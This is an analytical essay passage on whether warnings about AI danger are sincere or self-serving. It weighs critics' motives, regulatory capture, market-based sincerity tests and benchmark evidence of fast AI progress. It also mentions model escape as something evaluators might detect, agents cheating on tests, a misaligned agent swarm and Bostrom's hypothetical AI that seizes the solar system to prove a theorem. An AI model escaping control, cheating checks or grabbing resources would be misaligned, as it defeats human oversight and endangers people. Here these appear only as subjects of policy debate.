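In August another investor, Gavin Baker, had made nearly the opposite complaint, that Amodei's warnings were bad for business. According to The Indian Express (2026), he said on the *All-In* podcast that they had turned the public against AI and encouraged opposition to data centres, and he asked Amodei to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry". Burry thinks the warnings are advertising. He and Baker could both be right if the warnings hurt the industry as a whole but help Anthropic against its rivals, though that would need evidence.

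Baker also said several people he trusted had told him Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps "the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then thanked an Anthropic employee for setting the record straight, but added that many serious people believed the story because it matched Amodei's public statements. This is a weak defence, since people invent and repeat rumours that sound plausible.

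While he was the White House's adviser on AI, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-hosts the podcast, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". The Washington Examiner quoted the accusation with approval. Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest company, gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. According to Sacks, Anthropic frightens politicians into passing strict rules that it can easily afford to follow but its smaller competitors cannot.

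A safety rule can benefit large AI companies by driving out smaller competitors. Suppose a rule costs every AI company $20 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion would spend about 0.03% of it on compliance, but a startup with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The large company might then gain more from the disappearance of startups than it spent on compliance.

Andreessen had made a more general version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that in the 1920s, Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they thought drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. In AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are company heads who would make more money if the government protected them from startups and free software. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win.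 He gave the example of the banking reforms after 2008. Politicians presented them as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", but the biggest banks grew even bigger afterward.

The Baptists and bootleggers argument is a useful warning about how laws turn out. Andreessen took it too far when he counted people as probable bootleggers if a university or campaign group pays them to criticise AI. By that standard, we should distrust bridge inspectors because they would have less work if bridges never fell down. But he also wrote that questioning people's motives isn't enough, and he went on to argue against the Baptists on the merits.

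### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered Baker on 15 August. He wrote that Silicon Valley treats all regulation as capture, while many people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power, and that the truth depends on what each rule requires. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier labs and favour smaller competitors. His example was SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which he said exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

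A threshold like that largely resolves the worry about a startup with revenue of $40 million. It doesn't help a challenger that has just grown large enough to cross it, and politicians can lower it later. Still, anyone who accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture should be able to name the rule that shuts competitors out. Some critics have tried, including the Washington Examiner, which pointed to new liability costs, disclosure laws and limits on exporting the chips that AI data centres need.

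The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* recounts that the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's own models after the company had spent months lobbying for controls on chips. If the alarm was a strategy for getting helpful regulation, it was risky, because frightened governments don't always regulate the way a company would like.

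Sacks had a stronger argument when he turned from Anthropic's motives to the effects of regulation, which legislators need to consider and can debate without knowing what Amodei secretly wants. He said that an AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for their queues. Models would have to wait for testing and approval, he argued, and China would not accept the same limits. Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates its sandwich shops and still has more than 3,000 restaurants, although he admitted that big chains find the rules easier to follow. He added that China already has some AI laws that are stricter than America's.

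Amodei also rejected the charge that he had turned people against AI. He said that he discussed benefits and risks about equally, and that the public distrusts companies and governments in general. In his view, the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. He thought curing cancer would do more for the industry's reputation than a marketing campaign.

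In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which called for laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and the speed of AI development, including limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By then Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. He also wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

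Some people who fear AI more than Amodei does are unconvinced. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that it is racing to build superintelligence along with everybody else. Amodei's justification is that others would build it anyway, and less carefully. That could well be true, but someone who wanted to run a very profitable AI company and feel good about it would say the same thing.

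### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some of the industry's harshest critics also think that talk of extinction serves the AI companies, but they see too little regulation as the problem. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who led research on AI ethics at Google until a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender. They have argued since at least 2023 that talk of hypothetical superintelligence distracts from what companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers, stealing data and concentrating power.

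The Coxon affair annoyed them for the same reason. Prospect reported that Bender objected to whom the news coverage treated as experts. In her view, interviewers were awestruck by people from the industry, whether they promised miracles or doom, and put its critics in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, wrote that regulations built "around a future fantasy" would make us lose sight of where the real power lies. The present harms Prospect listed include floods of low-quality text and images, theft of intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres and lost jobs.

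Swoboda and colleagues (2025) treated the distraction argument as one of three popular arguments against existential risk that needed a careful reconstruction, because critics had mostly made them in newspapers and interviews. Broken into premises, it needs at least these:

1. Talk of extinction reduces the attention that people pay to present harms.
2. This makes those harms worse, for example because governments fail to act on them.
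3. Present harms deserve the attention more.

It follows that people should talk less about extinction.

The first premise, that worry about catastrophe draws attention away from present problems, is an empirical claim. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested it in 2025 in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. The surveys of AI researchers are consistent with this result, since many more of them are very concerned about false information than about AI with badly set goals. But the experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines, and warnings of catastrophe could still take up a legislature's limited time.

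That makes the claim about government action the most interesting of the three. A minister with a small staff might spend a year on rules for future models and never address copyright. But some measures help with both future risks and present harms. Outside evaluators working in a lab could report discrimination or lax security as well as signs of a model escaping. They would not help an illustrator whose pictures a company had used without paying, so the critics are right about some harms and not others.

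Whether present harms deserve more attention than extinction depends partly on how likely extinction is. Time spent on a negligible risk is wasted, but a 5% chance would make the case for attention much stronger, and calling the danger a fantasy wouldn't refute it. The critics therefore need a separate argument that the danger is remote. Even if all three premises are true, they only support a conclusion about what to discuss, because a danger can distract from other problems and still be real.

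Bender's complaint about expertise holds up better, since building AI is a different skill from judging its effects on society. Investing in AI is also a different skill from judging those effects, so the complaint applies to investors too.

### The sceptics' interests

Andreessen's firm a16z has invested in AI companies including xAI and the French company Mistral, which publishes many of its models for anyone to download. Strict rules on such models could cost a16z a great deal. Sacks co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures, and Huang's company might sell fewer chips if the AI race slowed.

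Burry's interest is different. Ren (2025) reports in *Does Michael Burry Get Value Investing... or AI?* that his fund bought put options on Nvidia and the data company Palantir that year. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. Someone who holds such options has a reason to say that AI doesn't work very well, as Burry more or less does.

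The sceptics have also spent money on politics. In August 2025 a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Anthropic funded the other side in February 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation.

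Brockman's role is a problem for Burry's argument, because OpenAI's president would be unlikely to pay for a campaign against regulation if the leading labs were using fear to obtain it. OpenAI may have changed its strategy after the events of 2026, or Brockman and Altman may disagree. Either way, it is hard to describe the company as following one consistent plan.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks advanced AI is extremely dangerous, has turned suspicion of motives on the sceptics more systematically. His taxonomy of objections to AI risk includes a group for biased objections, alongside others for objections about priorities, technical matters and ethics. The bias may come from money, since researchers and companies depend on continued progress in AI, or from people's reluctance to think badly of their life's work. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive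 Survey*, which he co-wrote, also compares doubts about AI risk with other scepticism about science.

Some scepticism is surely motivated, given the billions of dollars at stake. But the survey classifies the sceptics' views by the type of mistaken thinking behind them, which assumes that the views are mistaken. A sceptic could classify fears of AI in the same way, attributing some to a wish to sell books and others to the enjoyment of feeling that one alone can see what is coming, but neither classification would help establish how dangerous AI is.

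Investors also do not all say what their investments would lead one to expect. Bill Ackman, another well-known hedge fund manager, warned of "Terminator risk" after the Hugging Face break-in, Webull reported.

### What a conflict of interest can show

Suppose that you think there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. You then hear the head of a lab say that it is. If he would say this with 90% probability were it true and 30% were it false, you should raise your estimate to 25%:

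0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

If you then learn that he profits from the warning and would have issued it with 90% probability whether or not it was true, your estimate should return to 10%, because the warning is no longer evidence. It should not fall below 10%, because a motive to issue a warning isn't evidence that the warning is false.

The same calculation explains why people care about what a speaker gives up. Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, so he gained nothing by raising the company's value. He had been there only about four months, and fame can also be a reward. Still, his resignation makes it more likely that he meant what he said, though it doesn't make him better at predicting the future.

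A conflict of interest also matters more when outsiders can't check a claim for themselves. When Amodei describes what goes on inside Anthropic, they mostly have to trust him, and his interests are a good reason not to. When he argues that a misaligned swarm of agents would be dangerous, they can examine the reasoning, and its quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. Tobacco companies had a strong motive for decades to deny that smoking causes cancer, but it was research on smokers that proved them wrong. Similarly, a disease can be deadly even though vaccine makers profit when people fear it.

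The practical response to this suspicion is to get evidence from someone other than the labs. Embedded evaluators would supply some of it, if the lab does not choose them, pay them and decide what they may publish. Surveys of researchers and forecasters also help, because most respondents do not own a frontier lab. They generally estimate a lower risk than Hubinger does, but few share Burry's view that there is nothing to fear.

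### Why worried people don't bet against the market

The economist Tyler Cowen has used a different test of sincerity since 2023, asking people who expect an AI disaster whether they are shorting the market. Shorting a share means borrowing and selling it in the hope of buying it back later at a lower price. If these people really expect a catastrophe, they should expect shares to fall and bet accordingly. And if many well-informed investors expected one, prices would have fallen already. Cowen's challenge therefore raises doubts about both the sincerity and the accuracy of the warnings.

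It is reasonable to ask why people who warn of extinction don't bet on it, because a bet, unlike a warning, loses money if it is wrong. But nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. Suppose you short $10,000 of shares. If AI kills everyone, your profit is worth nothing to you. If AI makes companies much richer first and the shares triple, you have to pay $30,000 to buy them back, a loss of $20,000. Losses like that could bankrupt you years before the extinction you correctly predicted.

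Share prices may also be a poor guide to the risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 5% chance that humanity will die out within a year. If it does, shares will be worthless, but so will cash, gold and government bonds. The danger therefore gives an investor no reason to sell her shares and hold one of those instead, so share prices needn't fall when the danger rises.

Cowen's test works much better for disasters that people survive, such as the takeover of the internet that Amodei feared, which he thought could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Markets would reopen afterward, and anybody who had bought put options on the right companies could become rich. It is fair to ask why someone who is confident that this will happen soon has bet nothing on it. But Amodei only said that it could happen, and if the chance of a crash is small, the options can easily cost more than their expected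 payoff.

People can also bet on extinction if they are paid first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has been warning about AI for over twenty years. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The bet is effectively a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who expects to die before repayment should be happy to borrow at that rate, which suggests that expectations of extinction would show up in interest rates sooner than in share prices.

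Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made that argument in 2023. In a standard simple model, the interest rate after inflation is

r = ρ + θg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected yearly growth in what they consume, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. People save less if they may not live to spend their savings, or if they expect to have plenty later anyway, and borrowers then have to offer them more interest. Expecting either a disaster or an AI boom should therefore raise long-term rates, and the three authors took the low rates of the time as a sign that investors expected neither within about thirty years.

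If impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and θ is 1, the rate is 3%. Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, which would raise the rate to about 4%. If AI made consumption grow by 10% a year and posed no danger, the rate would be 11%. The superforecasters' 0.38% risk by the end of the century is about 0.005% a year, which no one could detect.

Interest rates could show whether investors expect explosive growth or a very large danger, but not whether they expect a small danger. Even a rise of a full percentage point would be hard to interpret, because rates also rise when governments borrow more or companies compete for money to build data centres. A rise caused by AI could equally well reflect hopes of growth or fears of danger.

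Prices also reflect only what investors believe, and investors can be slow to react. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020 because of the new coronavirus, but American shares kept rising to a record on 19 February before they crashed. Calm markets are some evidence that most people with money don't expect a disaster soon, but that offers little reassurance if most of them have never thought about it.

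### Overpriced shares

Burry does bet on his opinions, but his main bet is about prices. He says large technology companies are inflating their profits. *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he accused Meta and Oracle in particular. The dispute is about depreciation, the yearly cost a company records as its equipment wears out. If a company spends $60 billion on servers and says they will last six years, it records a cost of $10 billion a year. If the servers will actually be obsolete in three, the true cost is $20 billion a year, and the company is overstating its yearly profit by $10 billion.

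He may well be right about this, whether or not AI is dangerous. In a post that Moneywise quoted, Burry himself wrote that investors went mad for shares in the radio company RCA in the 1920s, and that the shares later lost about 98% of their value but radio went on growing for decades. If AI companies' shares fell by as much, their models would still exist, and other companies could buy the data centres cheaply.

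A crash would probably slow AI development for a while, since the labs depend on investors' money. Burry was hoping for one by October to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from going public, according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026). A crash might also tempt a struggling lab to save money on safety. The technology's capabilities are better evidence of whether it is dangerous than its makers' share prices.

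## How far AI has progressed since 2015

In 2015, people who called AI progress slow were mostly judging by demonstrations, such as robots that took minutes to open a door. Researchers now have better measurements, but good ones are hard to design. An exam that challenges a weak model is too easy for a strong one, so researchers can learn little about the speed of progress by comparing a score of 90% on last year's exam with 5% on this year's.

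METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

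### How METR builds a time horizon

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times, checks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results:

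P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the t at which P equals 0.8, which is a quarter of h if b is 1.

An AI agent with a two-hour time horizon is expected to succeed about 50% of the time on test tasks that take a person two hours. The agent usually finishes much sooner than a person would, but it can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the agent to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, because an experienced employee would often be quicker. Success is also less random than one might expect from a 50% rate. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third,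 always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

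These are METR's figures from January 2026. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The intervals are wide, but even the bottom of Claude Opus 4.5's is about 25 times the top of GPT-4's.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026). For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. That is more than 270 times GPT-4's horizon, or about eight doublings in three years.

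METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because the best models could do nearly all of them. It had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed the set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%.

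*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder collection of tasks that METR released on 20 November, which are much longer and more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

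### Puzzles and mathematics problems

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the set in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and the foundation published a second score of 99.9% for it the same day.

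The difference came from the harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. The foundation explained in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to help the model keep track of a long game. The lower score is the fair one to compare with other models' scores. It is still a very large improvement in six months, although labs may have trained their models on similar games once they knew what the test was like.

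FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 research-level problems. Epoch later corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a new Tier 4 with 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of them in September and the last one soon after, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

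The two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if two fifths of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model of 2025 would have solved only about 8% of the rest. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has seen many of its problems.

### The proofs claimed in November

A model can't have memorised the solution to an unsolved problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

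By the next day, independent mathematicians had run several checking programs on the code and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. But Lean checks only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. A few days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted that nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported doing so. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was nevertheless 98 or 99% sure the proof was correct.

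Claude worked with Alpöge, who chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including some that Alpöge admits he can't yet explain. Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, had been shocked in October when OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker result. He called the new result "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

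Other claims have been checked less, partly because of what the labs chose to release. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes mathematicians' complaints about OpenAI's secrecy. The Navier–Stokes problem in the table is about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, and the Yang–Mills problem about the mathematical basis of particle physics.

| Claim | What the lab or team released | What outsiders had checked |
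|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude, 20 November | A short note and 17.4 million lines of Lean | The logical steps, but not yet that the code states the right problem |
| Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | A 79-page paper and Lean code, without a numerical certificate that the proof needs | No full check reported |
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI, 8 September | A paper and Lean code | A Cambridge-led team found that the code and the paper contain different proofs, though its leader thinks the code is probably right |
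| Yang–Mills theory exists, OpenAI, 26 October | No proof; OpenAI is withholding 1,147 pages | Nothing, while a committee of five physicists studies it |

In September Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued that the summer's mathematical results were less original than they looked. That may be true of many of them, but it is hard to say of the Riemann hypothesis. It is more plausible that mathematics makes AI look more capable than it is, because a model can try thousands of bad arguments and keep the one that passes the check, and most work offers no such check. *Understanding AI* suggests we may end up with models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

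Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, turned the solar system into computers to do it. Claude apparently proved the hypothesis without doing anything similar. This is mildly reassuring, but Bostrom's scenario assumed an AI that could rebuild the solar system, which Claude cannot do.

Some results may matter outside mathematics. Zvi reported in *AI #197* that in early December American security agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* lists a newspaper report that the warnings concern an unpublished discovery by AI, but marks it as a rumour.

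### Whether progress is speeding up

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that figure.

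Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

OpenAI's data show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of an index by Epoch AI, and that Epoch estimates 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 17% faster. Anthropic may also have been catching up with the leaders for part of the period.

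Even a real doubling would not show that AI is about to improve itself without limit. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he had thought. For progress to keep accelerating after that, each improvement would have to make the next one come faster, even without more computing power. He has become only moderately more confident that this would happen, because researchers may run short of computers for their experiments.

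### What the benchmarks leave out

Most jobs require success more than half the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer and investor Naam, puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% reliability at only about four hours, and other reports put it nearer three. If b is 1 in METR's formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. This is just an illustration, because METR considers its tasks unsuitable for measuring 99% reliability. But the 80% horizon has grown at much the same rate as the 50% horizon, and unreliable work is still useful when mistakes are easy to spot.

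Benchmarks can also be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. At least 59% had flawed checks that rejected correct answers, The Decoder reported. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Rejecting correct answers makes models look worse than they are, while training on the problems makes them look better, so a flawed benchmark doesn't necessarily exaggerate progress.

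Naam's main evidence comes from real work at AI companies. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure above what the raw data imply to allow for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmark trends are 33 times higher than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times higher than the one for Google.

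Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. An insider might finish some tasks up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR pays, so what METR counts as an hour-long task might take a few minutes inside a company. That can't explain the whole 33-fold gap, and the rest is probably because real work is messy. A researcher's request may be vague or depend on last week's conversation, and often no program can score the result.

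Naam also argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula, fitted to those four success rates, gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew much less, from about 13 minutes to 17.

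Four numbers are too few for a precise estimate, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the models improved. Still, the calculation suggests that both sides can be right, because the agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing a share of short ones. People have seen a lot of progress this year if they are willing to check the agents' work, but little if they want to hand it over unchecked.

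The agents' success rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring a model's training but 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

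In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes OpenAI's newest model as brilliant at very hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants. Most of the user feedback he collected was negative.

### Effects on business

The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The State of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%, which is too low for the technology to have already transformed business.

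Better tools for one step of a job often just move the delay to the next. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

However, profit is an imperfect measure of usefulness. If every company in an industry adopts the same tool, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. Anthropic's fast-growing revenue shows that buyers expect the tools to be worth paying for, though some may be mistaken.

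AI's effect on jobs so far is also mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

### Robots and Rodney Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about technology and promised to score them every year until 2050. This makes his predictions easier to check than those of most people on either side of the debate. Most of the dates are the earliest he thought something could happen.

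| Prediction | No earlier than | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major American city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | 2021 | Right, if suburbs don't count: Waymo opened a service outside Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Such taxis in ten major American cities | 2025 | Right: Waymo served only a few cities at the end of 2024 |
| Driverless taxis that pick people up and drop them anywhere within part of a major American city | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years: Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 |
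| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Too early to score |
| Dexterous robot hands that are generally available | 2030 | Too early to score |
| An expensive robot that can get around almost any American home | 2030 | Too early to score |

Brooks was too pessimistic about driverless taxis. Waymo's passengers ride with nobody at the wheel, which is what most people understand by the term, although Brooks could point out that remote staff still help the cars in situations the software can't handle. He was much closer than Elon Musk, who said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

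A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something arrives before the given date, so a later date is less likely to be wrong. Brooks deserves credit mainly for predictions that contradicted confident forecasts at the time, such as his prediction that driverless taxis would spread slowly.

Walking robots have improved greatly since the 2015 contest. In April 2025 a humanoid robot ran a half marathon in Beijing in about two hours and 40 minutes, with one fall and three battery changes. Using hands is harder for robots than walking. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argued that developers train robots mostly on video, which leaves out touch, although a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He expects the successful "humanoids" of 2040 to have wheels.

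The home robots now on offer are a good test of Brooks's view. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid that would do housework, but a remote human operator was to take over chores it had not learned. A buyer who needs that operator still relies on a person to do the housework, so the robot does not contradict Brooks's predicted date for home robots unless it can work without an operator.

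Software has a large advantage over robotics because developers can collect text cheaply and run millions of attempts at once, while a robot has to handle real objects and may break them. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied its method to other skills, including self-driving, though with weaker data. It found exponential trends in other fields too, but the time horizons differed greatly, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

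### Forecasts that can be graded

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked entrants in a tournament how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists said 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%, according to the institute's 2025 review. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached the gold-medal standard. The same superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%. Their error about mathematics weakens the case for deferring to them on extinction, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about it.

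The institute's more recent panel may be making the same mistake. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It is too early to check the forecast, but the institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

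People who expected very fast progress have made mistakes too. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicted that by now AI would complete software tasks that take a person months. METR's best figure is about a week, so the prediction was several times too high on the scale the scenario used. Naam finds that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than a hundred.

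*AI 2027* also forecast how much AI would speed up AI research, and on that measure it was, if anything, too slow. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's finding at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had moved his own dates later, but after METR's report he said he now expects an intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all", according to a statement quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He is responding to evidence, but his repeated revisions suggest that the latest date is not firm.

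Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had seen good arguments for AI reaching an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell well short. He then expected AI to speed up research by 15 to 30% in 2026, but METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

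Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought agents could not yet do the work of an employee, partly because they didn't keep learning on the job, and that fixing such faults would take about that long. His forecast can't be checked until 2035, and the evidence from the year since is mixed. Agents have become far more capable, but OpenAI's researchers still supply most of the main ideas and judge which ones are worth testing.

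### Which kinds of overhype the evidence supports

The record contradicts the claim that AI software has progressed slowly since 2015. METR's figures would still show growth after correcting for any plausible error, and the speed of progress surprised mathematicians and professional forecasters who had no financial stake in it. Andrew Ng and Brooks had reasonable grounds for their doubts at the time, but investors who repeat those doubts about software today need new evidence.

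Slow progress was also supposed to give people time to react. ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to mostly solved in six months, less time than most legislatures need to pass a law. If a dangerous ability develops that fast, people may not be ready for it even if they notice it.

AI does less for most companies than its sellers promise, and agents can do less real work unsupervised than their benchmark scores suggest. General-purpose home robots have lagged behind their advertising. Investors who say this have good evidence, which is a reason to doubt some companies' valuations and some alarming timelines. But a system that fails at a fifth of short office tasks can still prove theorems or find flaws in other people's software.

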